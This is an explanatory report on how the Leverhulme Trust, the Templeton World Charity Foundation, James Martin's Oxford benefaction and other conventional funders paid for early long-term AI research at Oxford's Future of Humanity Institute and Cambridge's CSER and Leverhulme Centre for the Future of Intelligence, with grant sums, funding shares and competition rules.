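# Leverhulme, Templeton and the other conventional funders of early research centres on long-term AI

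## Which funders and research centres are these, and why were they exceptions?

Long-term AI research studies what artificial intelligence at or above human level might do and how people should prepare for it. Before 2023, when governments began to set up institutes to test advanced AI, most of the money came from a handful of wealthy individuals and foundations who already feared that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. A few ordinary academic funders also supported the research. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research across many fields, granted up to £10 million for a new centre at Cambridge. The Templeton World Charity Foundation made two grants to another Cambridge centre, and a benefactor-funded school at Oxford paid most of the early costs of the oldest such institute.

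These exceptions matter because they help show who might support a subject like this. If funders with no prior stake in AI risk judged the work worth paying for, it could win money on normal academic terms, at least sometimes. If they funded it by luck, or because someone already worried about AI brought them the proposal, the grants are much weaker evidence of that.

### What the centres study

"Long-term" is a loose term. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes near-term issues as fairly well understood, with concrete examples in recent machine learning, and long-term issues as ones that might arise far in the future from much more capable and general systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran one of the Cambridge centres, gave examples of both in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation. His near-term example was a program that recommends loans and may learn from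 old records to favour white middle-class applicants. His long-term example was the problem of how to set a goal for a very capable general system so that it does not reach the goal in a way nobody foresaw or wants.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that researchers use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently and that the labels poorly capture the real differences between researchers. This matters when counting funding, because some of the centres' projects fit both labels.

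AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that could steer how people build and use AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out an agenda for it at Oxford in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). He distinguished governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building it. One of his questions is what international arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing each other dangerously for a short-lived advantage. Governance research and long-term AI research overlap only partly. Work on a treaty to prevent such a race belongs to both, but a proof about how an artificial agent learns is only long-term AI research, and a study of current rules for face recognition is governance research with little long-term content.

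### The three centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. FHI brought philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together to study what it called "big-picture questions for human civilization", and tried to shield these researchers from ordinary academic pressures. It closed in April 2024.

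The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge dates from 2012. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The university announced the plan that November and named three founders: the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped found Skype. Price had met Tallinn by chance, and was struck that someone from the industry thought, on his gloomier days, that an AI accident was a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease.

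The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also at Cambridge, opened in October 2016 with Price as its academic director and with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price said in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that its purpose was to build a community of researchers who would help people make the best of AI "as it develops over coming decades". Its brief extended beyond long-term AI research. CSER's announcement of the grant, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), promised work on opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". CSER and CFI both continue as parts of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

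### How academic research gets its money

Most university research of this kind is funded by project grants. A researcher sends a funder a proposal with a question, a method, a list of staff and a budget. The funder asks other academics to judge it, a process called peer review, and a panel ranks the proposals and funds those at the top until the money runs out. Each grant is fixed-term, covering a set project for a set period, and when it ends the staff need another grant or another job. An endowment can support a post or a centre indefinitely, because the university invests the capital and spends the returns. The Leverhulme grant was long, at ten years, but it was still fixed-term.

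Grant terms can be tight. In 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes Britain's seven research councils, invited proposals for projects costing up to £1.2 million over at most two years. It offered to pay 80% of the full economic cost, which includes overheads (the project's share of the university's buildings, administration and computing).

Charities typically cover less of the cost of research than the research councils do. According to UKRI (2023), universities recovered 69% of the full cost of research for the councils in 2021/22, and 57% for UK charities. At 57%, a charity's £1 million supports work that costs about £1.75 million, and the university has to find the other £750,000. The shortfall was probably smaller when the three centres were starting out. Times Higher Education's *Universities’ research costs shortfall rises again* gives a recovery rate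 across all research of 66.6% in 2024–25, down from a peak of 77.8% in 2010–11. Still, a university that accepts a trust's grant usually has to add money of its own, so it has to want the work somewhat for its own sake.

Funders also differ in who picks the subject. In targeted funding, as UKRI's *Funding modes* defines it, the funder sets a narrower remit and researchers apply within it. In applicant-led funding, which funders have long called "responsive mode", researchers propose their own ideas in an open-topic competition. This is the obvious route for a subject that no funder has made a priority. King's College London's *Understanding universities' costs* (2025) puts the research councils' responsive funding at £2 billion in 2023–24.

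In principle, anyone with a university post could have asked a research council to fund a study of machines cleverer than people, but the councils divide research by discipline. At least 51% of a proposal normally has to fall within one council's remit. Reviewers also tend to judge from inside their own fields, so work that spans several can fall between the "cracks", as UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (2026) acknowledges. A proposal on how rival states would behave if one of them came close to human-level AI, for example, may contain no new algorithm to interest a computer scientist on the panel and no data to interest a political scientist.

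UKRI tried to remedy this with a pilot that offered £65 million for projects spanning at least two councils. The first round drew 979 outline proposals for 36 awards, a success rate below 4%. The low rate is better evidence of demand than of bias, since any new fund attracts many applicants. The comments are stronger evidence of bias. Council staff thought several winning projects would have failed in the usual competitions, and one applicant had spent about five years on an idea that "just didn't fit anywhere". This evidence concerns interdisciplinary research in the 2020s, much of it on health and the environment, rather than AI risk a decade earlier. But AI risk was a stranger subject, and it would be odd if its researchers had found it easier to get funding through the same system.

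People at the centres certainly thought academic funding was hard to get. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, lists what academic funders prefer: high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. The institute started with none of these. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Outside academics also sat on the appointment panels, which limited whom the institute could hire.

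Respectability was another obstacle. Price conceded in 2012 that some of CSER's concerns could sound like science fiction, and argued that this made things worse, because if the risks were real, their reputation would keep them out of "serious" investigation. A subject with that reputation needs results to win grants and grants to get results. CSER was announced in November 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

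### Conventional funders and AI-risk donors

One way out of the loop is funding from an AI-risk donor, someone who entered the field because they were already concerned about advanced AI or existential risk. Tallinn and Elon Musk are examples, and the largest institutional one is the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Such donors share the researchers' premises and can ignore the boundaries between disciplines. Dafoe wrote the 2018 agenda with like-minded scholars, policymakers and philanthropists in mind, those "who prioritize addressing extreme stakes". Many of them were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

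A conventional funder is a trust, research council, foundation or university benefactor whose giving was not built around concern about AI or existential risk. Applicants have to make the case for long-term AI research to it from the beginning, and it weighs that case against proposals on subjects such as malaria or medieval law. The Leverhulme, Templeton and Oxford money is interesting if, as claimed, few funders of this sort paid for any long-term AI research before 2023.

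James Martin was only partly a conventional funder. He was a futurist who wrote about where technology was taking the world, and he gave money to Oxford, where he had studied, for a school of interdisciplinary research that bore his name. FHI was one of the school's institutes and got its first funding through it. A graduate's gift to his old university is conventional in form, and most of the school's other institutes worked on more specific topics than humanity's long-term future. But Martin also believed that this century would be a "make or break" one for humanity, and Sandberg remembers him taking a special interest in FHI and arguing for it on visits to Oxford.

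Martin still fits better among the conventional funders. He worried about many interlocking problems, of which AI was at most one, and FHI did not make AI its main subject until about 2011, years after his first gift. But it is a close call. Counting Martin as a donor driven by existential risk would remove most of FHI's early income from the list of exceptions, leaving only Cambridge.

The Cambridge cases are also ambiguous, because the money came from outside the circle of people worried about AI but many of the applicants came from inside it. Tallinn was a founder of CSER. When CFI won its grant, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named Bostrom as the head of its Oxford branch.

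### The field in 2014

How unusual was it, then, for a trust or a foundation to pay for such work? An early survey gives the scale. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) appeared three years before the grantmaker's first major grant to FHI, when it was still deciding which causes to look at more closely. It covers risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from asteroids and engineered pathogens to intelligent machines, and it names seven organisations devoted to such risks in general:

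- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI
- the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies
- the Lifeboat Foundation
- the Global Challenges Foundation

Together they spent a few million dollars a year. FHI and MIRI were the largest, at about $1.1 million each. FHI had the equivalent of twelve full-time staff. CSER had one employee, shared with FHI, and was applying to academic funding bodies for money to hire more.

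Open Philanthropy called the survey "rather cursory". It rested mainly on conversations with Carl Shulman of FHI and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, both of whom belonged to organisations on the list. They could easily have missed scholars who worked on similar questions under other names. But the total covers every kind of catastrophe. Only some of it went to AI, and only some of that to governance, so even a large undercount would leave a very small field.

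Shulman also reported that FHI won academic grants reliably enough to survive, but that they often obliged it to shift its research towards the funders' interests, and that repeated applications took up staff time. The Leverhulme grant came to just over $15 million across ten years, or about $1.5 million a year. Although four universities shared it, the annual amount was more than either of the two largest groups in the survey had been spending in total.

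## Who paid for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar ventures?

By 2014 FHI was one of the two largest groups in a very small field, and most of the money for its growth had come from outside the circle of people worried about AI. About three-fifths of the gifts and sponsorship it received up to 2016 came from James Martin's benefaction to Oxford, and about a fifth from an insurance company. Much of this money paid for work on other subjects, so these shares don't show how much supported research on AI.

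### James Martin's gift

Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made his career bringing computers into business and government. He wrote more than a hundred textbooks, and his 1978 book *The Wired Society* predicted many of the ways telecommunications and the internet would change ordinary life, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*. In June 2005 he gave the university £60 million, then worth about $100 million, to found the Martin School, according to Guinnessy's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005). Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) puts the gift at more than £70 million and calls it the largest in Oxford's history at the time. Exchange rates or later additions may explain the difference. Martin later pledged a further $50 million, according to the Oxford Martin School.

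The gift was an endowment. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a news item from the European Union's research information service, puts the school's income at £3 million a year, indefinitely. That is 5% of £60 million, a normal rate of spending for an endowment. But the school funded most of its institutes for three years at a time, based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives. This is why FHI was initially set up to run for three years.

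Martin said he worried that researchers had become too specialised to deal with large problems. He also spoke in 2005 of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", which sounds close to Bostrom's concerns. The challenges listed with the launch were much more ordinary: climate change, inequality, population growth, food shortages, war, epidemics, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. The list covered AI only under the general heading of rapid technological change. The launch announcement named three of the first institutes, which worked on the mind, ageing and the environment.

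Other parts of Martin's life make him look less like an ordinary benefactor. He also gave money to a centre in Monterey, California, that bears his name and works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That gift suggests he was concerned about catastrophe, though from nuclear, chemical or biological war. In 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation, one of the seven organisations in Open Philanthropy's 2014 survey, gave him its annual award, which had also gone to Martin Rees. The award is weaker evidence of why he gave to Oxford two years earlier, because it mainly reflects the foundation's opinion of him. Neither the gift nor the award shows that he was particularly concerned about AI.

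### How Bostrom got a share of it

The size and date of the gift are on record, and so is FHI's place in the school from the start. How Bostrom got some of the money is less certain, because the account depends on memories about twenty years old. Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty and had already come across Martin. By Ough's account, Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in using technology to improve human abilities, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom hoped this could include his own subjects, and put his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

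Ough also recounts, as institute lore, that Oxford liked to seat its big donors next to interesting academics at dinner, and that Bostrom talked to Martin at these dinners about existential risk and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go far beyond their present bodies and minds. One FHI veteran told Ough that Martin was "blown away". Bostrom can no longer say which dinner happened when, and insists that there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013 and left no account of his own.

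Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* suggests that Oxford's £60 million did not come from one dinner conversation, although its shorter telling puts the dinner before the gift. If Savulescu's tip was right, Martin had decided to fund research on the future before Bostrom made his pitch, so the dinner could at most explain why FHI got a share of the money. That share was small, enough for a few people for three years.

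Martin's first grant was not for AI research. Someone reading the Future of Humanity Institute's founding web page in 2005 would have expected an institute for bioethics and futurology. The page set out four programmes: global catastrophic risks, ways to maximise human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the impact of future technologies. It mentions AI by name once, in the last programme, as one of two examples of a radical technology. The other is molecular manufacturing, which means building things atom by atom.

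### FHI's income up to 2016

The fullest account of the money is a footnote in Sandberg's history of the institute. It gives these sums:

| Where the money came from | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and its extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| A private donor, to supplement that programme | £225,000 | 2012–2014 |
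| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |

Sandberg also says that from 2005 to 2016, 60% of the funding came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. He does not say whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. If it does, the total is £4.16 million and the shares are 60.1%, 21.6% and 18.3%. If it does not, the total is £4.385 million and the shares are 57.0%, 20.5% and 22.5%. The first set is closer to Sandberg's split, but this is weak evidence that the £225,000 is included, since both sets become 60/20/20 when rounded to the nearest ten. Either way, Martin and Amlin together gave £3.4 million, which is 82% of the smaller total and 78% of the larger one.

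A bigger problem with the split is that it leaves out research grants. Its three shares add up to 100% without the European Union, yet Sandberg says the EU paid for FHI's first major project. This was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford team, shared between FHI and the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, took the part on improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. The split also omits the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council, both of which made grants to FHI before the end of 2015. The split is best read as a breakdown of gifts and sponsorship. FHI's total income was higher, and in the early years the missing part also came from conventional funders.

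### The budget in April 2014

*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (Beckstead, 2014) provides a check on these figures, as it records what FHI's manager said about its finances in spring 2014. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned that this might make him less critical of it, but the answers are mostly numbers. FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000, which paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator, and it had about £100,000 in reserve. More than 80% of its funding came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects, due to end in August 2015 and April 2016.

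The two projects were almost certainly Amlin's and the Martin School's, although "academic funders" suggests research councils and peer review. Amlin's three-year collaboration began in 2013, which fits the 2016 end date, and the Martin School's programme on future technology fits the other project. The sums also fit. Amlin's £0.9 million over three years is £300,000 a year, and the Martin School's £1.2 million comes to between £300,000 and £400,000 a year, depending on how long the programme lasted. Together they would have covered nearly all of a £700,000 budget.

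This also clears up a contradiction in the Oxford Martin School's own publications. *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates it to 2015. They can both be right, because the first grant ran out in 2012 but the technology programme carried on under the same director in the same offices.

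In 2014, after nine years, FHI still depended on one company and the benefactor who had started it. It had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected new applications to succeed, and some did, but FHI had not yet replaced the project that paid Bostrom's salary.

### What Amlin paid for

Amlin funded research on insurance risk, not AI. Insurers and reinsurers, which insure the insurers, use mathematical models to estimate what a hurricane or an earthquake might cost them, and the industry shares a small number of leading models. If one of these contains a mistake, many companies will misjudge the same risk in the same direction, and a single disaster could hurt all of them at once. The banking crisis of 2007–8 had shown how much damage this kind of shared error could do, and Amlin wanted to know whether insurance was exposed to something similar.

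The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced a project with three full-time researchers and a project leader, under Bostrom's direction. FHI told Beckstead that one researcher cost about £77,000 a year, including travel, events and a share of the office staff. Four people at that rate would cost £308,000 a year, almost exactly what Amlin was paying.

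The main product was a white paper in November 2015. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), a working party of 30 academics and people from the industry wrote it, and it included a scorecard to help firms and regulators measure how much risk their reliance on models adds. Sandberg thinks the project was the first industry collaboration by Oxford's philosophy department. He admits that it "was not a natural fit" for FHI, which later handed the research over to a collaboration with an economics institute at Oxford.

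Amlin's funding helped indirectly by keeping the institute large enough to run conferences and employ managers while Bostrom and others worked on AI. But Amlin should not count as a funder of long-term AI research, which leaves FHI's early work on AI with very few conventional backers.

### What the Martin School paid for

That leaves the Martin School's £2.5 million, which at £77,000 a year each would pay for one researcher for about 32 years, or a team of three or four for nine years. The first £1.3 million covered a period when human enhancement was FHI's largest subject, so only some of it can have gone to work on AI.

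The £1.2 million for future technology is a much better candidate. Its formal purpose was to study "long-range technological change" and the social effects of technologies that might transform society. The programme started in 2011, just as FHI was turning to AI. It brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, to whom Sandberg gives much of the credit for the institute's AI conferences. It also produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. That study covers AI's effects on employment and hardly discusses AI at or above human level.

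The programme's most important product was probably Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines far cleverer than people could be extremely dangerous unless their makers learned to control them. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew too large and became *Superintelligence*. According to Beckstead's notes, one project paid for both Bostrom's salary and FHI's core activities until August 2015, and the date suggests that this project was the Martin School's programme. So a conventional benefactor seems to have paid Bostrom's salary for at least the later years of the writing.

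*Superintelligence* then changed who paid for FHI. Musk praised the book in public and soon became a donor. Sandberg writes that the institute's funding rose substantially after the book's success. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, awarded FHI's researchers $1.8 million in its first round of grants, which distributed money from Musk. This was about £1.2 million, as much as the Martin School had put into the whole technology programme. Conventional funders had supported FHI first, when its existence depended on a few hundred thousand pounds a year, and their money helped to attract the AI-risk donors.

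Individuals had already paid for some of the work most plainly about AI. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and a large donation from Alexander Tamas paid for Dewey's fellowship. At one point FHI paid Armstrong from its unassigned funds until it could find a grant for him, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, where Armstrong also guessed that fewer grant conditions would mean more work on AI risk. Private donors helped because, although the Martin School would pay for a philosopher to think about the future of technology in general, it was harder to get funding for work on the safety of machines that did not yet exist.

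### Research grants from Leverhulme and the research councils

FHI also applied for grants in the ordinary way. By April 2014, more than a year before the Leverhulme Trust's award for CFI, it had won a grant from the Trust for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The grant paid for the philosopher Toby Ord, part of Hilary Greaves's time, and a new researcher. Greaves directed the project, and Bostrom was on the team.

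Suppose one possible future has 6 billion people, each with a well-being of 7 on some scale, and another has 10 billion, each with a well-being of 5. Someone who cares about average well-being will prefer the first, while someone who cares about the total will prefer the second, which has 50 billion against 42 billion. Many philosophers dislike both answers and have proposed other rules, but several mathematical proofs seem to show that no rule can satisfy every condition people find compelling. The project set out to reassess the candidate rules in light of these proofs. The project's website, Population Ethics, justified the work by its relevance to climate policy and health care.

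These questions matter a great deal to anyone thinking about human extinction, because the loss looks far larger if the lives of people who would otherwise have existed count in full. But the public case for the grant did not depend on that argument or mention AI. The grant is good evidence that the Leverhulme Trust was willing to fund people at FHI to work on a recognised problem in moral philosophy, but little evidence of whether it would pay for research on AI.

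In the same month, FHI had a joint application in the final round at Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council. The application was for part of Sandberg's salary and half of a postdoctoral researcher's for one year, which was very little for a process with several rounds. Research council money also paid for less staff time than the same amount from a donor. According to Beckstead's notes, Oxford had to charge the full economic cost of posts that a council funded, but could usually waive this for posts that a philanthropist funded.

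The one big success in open competition came in August 2015, when the European Research Council gave Bostrom a €2 million Advanced Grant, which funds established researchers to work on a subject they choose. His project, UnPrEDICT, aimed to improve on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should hold back from an activity that might do grave harm until scientists have settled how dangerous it is. Bostrom objected, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), that the research needed to settle the question can be dangerous too. For example, scientists may have to make a more contagious virus to find out whether a virus could become more contagious, and the principle doesn't make clear whether they should. It also doesn't account for uncertainty about values, such as how much people today owe to future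 generations, and some decisions depend more on these values than on the science.

AI appeared in only one of the proposal's three parts, according to CORDIS's summary. The first part was a method for making decisions when people are unsure which moral view is right. It drew partly on voting theory, giving each moral view something like a vote, weighted by how plausible it seems. The second part extended the method to cases where people are also unsure of the facts. The third applied the result to three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "automation and machine intelligence".

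In practice AI made up more of the project than that. A case study of information that is dangerous to spread had replaced geoengineering by the time of CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021. The machine intelligence study was already well advanced, with a long report by the engineer Eric Drexler on how advanced AI might develop. Of the fourteen publications in CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution*, four are plainly about advanced AI, and a fifth, on whether attackers or defenders gain as both invest more, came out of the project's work on how AI might develop. The rest deal with biological risks, natural extinction rates, decision theory and similar subjects. About a third is a fair first guess at AI's share of the output, though a count of titles is a poor guide to how a team spent €2 million, and some of these papers probably had other funders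 as well.

This grant is the clearest case at Oxford of a public funder paying for long-term AI research through normal academic competition. To win it, Bostrom had to offer the council a general theory of decisions under uncertainty, with AI as an example. He was by then a well-known professor with a bestselling book. CSER, which had no such record, had submitted a large proposal to the same council a little earlier, and the council nearly approved it before turning it down.

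By March 2017 FHI's income was about £1 million a year, and most of it still came from academic grants, as Open Philanthropy (2017) reported when it announced its first large grant to the institute. It named the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals as funders. The Future of Life Institute was passing on Musk's money, so some of these "academic grants" may have been money given to reduce AI risk. Within two years Open Philanthropy's grants were far larger than all the others.

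### Stanford, Berkeley and Stockholm

Three other ventures from the same period sound as if they belong with these centres. The closest is Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2014 with a gift from Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and Mary Horvitz. It is long-term mainly in that it is meant to last a century. A standing committee appoints a new panel of experts every five years or so to report on the state of AI and its effects on society. The first panel, in 2016, looked at life in a typical North American city in 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The second panel's discussion of dangers, in 2021, focused mostly on problems that were already visible, such as discrimination, disinformation and too much faith in technical solutions.

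Horvitz is also hard to classify as a donor. He had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American association in 2008–09, so he was already interested in the question when he made his gift, though less alarmed than Tallinn or Musk. The gift set up a regular, mainstream review of AI but paid for very little study of machines at or above human level, so it counts at most as a marginal case of funding for research on long-term AI.

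The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, gave Berkeley $15 million in 2014 for what became the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. "Long-term" here refers to the future of computer security, so the grant does not count as early funding for research on long-term AI. The centre later took up AI policy as well, but Hewlett had not set out to fund that.

The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and in 2015 it published a report with FHI on twelve risks to civilisation, including AI. The Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy had set up the foundation in 2012 because he was worried about global catastrophes. He was mainly interested in how countries could govern such risks together, and AI was a small part of that. Since he was already concerned about existential risk, his support doesn't show what a conventional funder would do.

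## How did the Leverhulme Trust come to fund a centre on the future of AI?

In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust opened a competition for large research centres on subjects of the applicants' choosing, and Cambridge entered a proposal about the long-term future of AI. A year later the Trust picked it as one of four winners. The award, worth up to £10 million, was several times larger than any single grant FHI had won from a conventional funder.

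### The Trust and its money

William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, made his fortune from soap. When he died in 1925, he left some of his shares in Lever Brothers in trust to support certain trade charities and scholarships for research and education. The shares later became a holding in Unilever, the consumer goods company. In 1983 the High Court approved a split between the two causes, and since then the Leverhulme Trust has supported only research and education, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024).

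All of the Trust's income, £103.69 million in 2024, comes from investments (Charity Commission, *The Leverhulme Trust*), so the trustees have no living donor to please. Gordon Marshall, the Trust's director, said that several former Unilever employees sat on the board but that the company had no official role in funding decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report partly reproduced in Scherlund (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Ethics a New Focus at Cambridge University*.

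The Trust grew quickly in the years before the competition. It made about 337 grants worth £12.6 million in 1996, and by 2013 it was spending just over £50 million a year, as its outgoing chairman recalled in the annual report of the Leverhulme Trust (2023). Marshall put the 2013 figure at £80 million in a talk that year, so the two figures may measure different things, such as money paid out and money promised.

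The Trust funds every discipline except medicine, which has other large funders, and it normally leaves the choice of topic to applicants. Fundermental's *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013), a blog post by a member of the University of Kent's research office, reports that Marshall told academics there that applicants had chosen the topics of some 96% of awards. The exceptions were programme grants of up to £1.75 million, for which the trustees picked the area. The Trust handled about 4,000 applications a year with 14 staff, and the trustees made the final decisions with advice from reviewers and a small group of academics.

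Marshall also said that the Trust would not fund advocacy, research driven by government policy, or projects with an immediate commercial use. The first two exclusions could have been a problem for a centre interested in AI governance, since they ruled out campaigning for a treaty or writing rules for AI on a ministry's behalf. But a proposal to found a field of research was eligible, even if the results might later help the people who write rules and treaties.

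But Marshall, who had run the Economic and Social Research Council, said the Trust would be interested in strong work that the research councils found too risky or too interdisciplinary. He was speaking about applicants in general and did not mention AI, but researchers on AI risk had met both objections.

### The rules of the competition

The Trust announced the Leverhulme Research Centres competition on 10 December 2014. Each winner would get up to £10 million over ten years, nearly six times the maximum for a programme grant. In its January newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) said it wanted research of the greatest originality and "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that could transform understanding of a topic important to contemporary societies. It expected each centre to combine several disciplines, perhaps in a new way, and to become internationally recognised in its area.

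The newsletter added that the Trust had a reputation for encouraging work that was "perhaps somewhat higher risk", meaning the risk that the research would fail, not risks to humanity. That reputation suited a subject in which nobody could be sure of getting useful results.

Universities found some of this puzzling. In *Picking Winners* (2015), the Kent blogger Fundermental recalled phoning the Trust to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant. The staff, surprised by the question, said it just meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. A centre also had to be "realistic", and so new that it had no equivalent anywhere in the world.

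This last condition might have counted against Cambridge, because FHI had studied the long-term future of AI for years. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) called FHI the world's largest research institute working on responses to smarter-than-human AI. But Cambridge's proposal included FHI, the nearest thing to an equivalent centre, as a partner in the new one. The plan was also broader than FHI's or CSER's work on catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh described its core as safe AI over the long term, but said it also covered nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

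The most important rule for applicants was that each British university could lead only one bid, so a researcher with an idea for a centre first had to persuade their own university to choose it over their colleagues' ideas. A university could still join a bid led by another, which allowed Oxford and Imperial to be partners in Cambridge's proposal without giving up their own chance to lead one.

At Kent this internal contest took a few months. The research office advertised the scheme and gave academics six weeks to send in a three-page outline. Ten groups did so, on subjects with little in common, and a panel from several faculties had to choose one. Its members found this hard, partly because the proposals were good and partly because they had to guess what the Trust wanted. The office then wrote to all ten groups with the result.

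The limit of one application per university still appears in the University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026), and some universities now prepare for it well in advance. The timetable in the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* begins in August 2026 and includes a short outline, a pitching session, a longer form and a panel decision, all before the Trust opens the round in February 2027.

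### Cambridge's bid

Cambridge's announcements do not describe how the university chose its entry. If the process resembled Kent's, the AI proposal had to beat ideas from across a much larger university, which may have been as hard as beating the other universities' bids. The first people outside the field to back the idea would then probably have been Cambridge academics and administrators, some months before the Trust's reviewers saw it.

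According to the University of Cambridge (2015), Price's team developed the proposal with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's executive director. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) was the other main contributor. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, published by Trinity College, Cambridge, credits CSER and CRASSH with "pivotal roles", and Price said that such an ambitious proposal would have been impossible without CRASSH.

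CSER brought knowledge of the subject and the people in it to the application, but in 2014 it had only one employee, whom it shared with FHI, and no record of running a large grant. CRASSH, an established part of the university, brought experience of interdisciplinary projects.

The timing also helped the applicants. In January 2015, a month after the competition opened, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the new centre would build on the conference's agenda, and he thanked Musk for boosting the field. So the proposal drew on ideas and contacts that AI-risk donors had helped to pay for, even though the Trust itself had no background in AI risk.

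The number of competing bids is less clear. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) named the winners in its newsletter but gave neither the number of applications nor a shortlist. Britain has well over a hundred universities, and each could lead one bid. With four winners, the success rate would have been 4% if a hundred universities had entered and 10% if only forty had. These rates leave out the earlier round inside each university. If forty universities had each considered ten ideas, as Kent did, the winners would have been four of 400 ideas, or 1%. Kent may not have been typical, but the contest was probably much more competitive than the number of formal bids would suggest.

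### The award of December 2015

The Trust announced the result on 3 December 2015. It wrote in its newsletter that CFI would build up a new field, drawing on several disciplines, to study the "long-term impacts" of AI. The other three winners were centres for forensic science at Dundee, for designing functional materials (materials made to do a particular job) at Liverpool and for climate change mitigation at Sheffield.

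Cambridge's announcement of the same award promised work on the short term as well, but the Trust mentioned only the long term. This is good evidence that the Trust knew what it was funding. It chose to highlight the least familiar part of the plan, even though a study of jobs, privacy or driverless cars would have been easier to explain to a general reader.

The other winners suggest that AI had no special place in the Trust's plans. For the next round, the Trust again set no restriction on subject, and Marshall said in *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding* (Smith, 2017) that the boldest ideas would win. The 2018 winners studied wildfires, population and biodiversity, according to Research Professional News. The Trust had funded ten centres by 2023, and of the seven from the first two rounds, only CFI studied AI. In early 2025, when AI was a much more obvious choice,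 the three winners included a centre on how human life and AI interact, alongside centres on living in space and on slavery in war.

### How large was the grant?

A centre could receive at most £10 million. The Trust wrote "up to £10 million over 10 years" in its newsletters of 2015 and 2016, but Cambridge left out "up to" in its announcement, as have most later accounts. Even the Trust, in its 2023 report, described all ten centres as receiving £10 million each.

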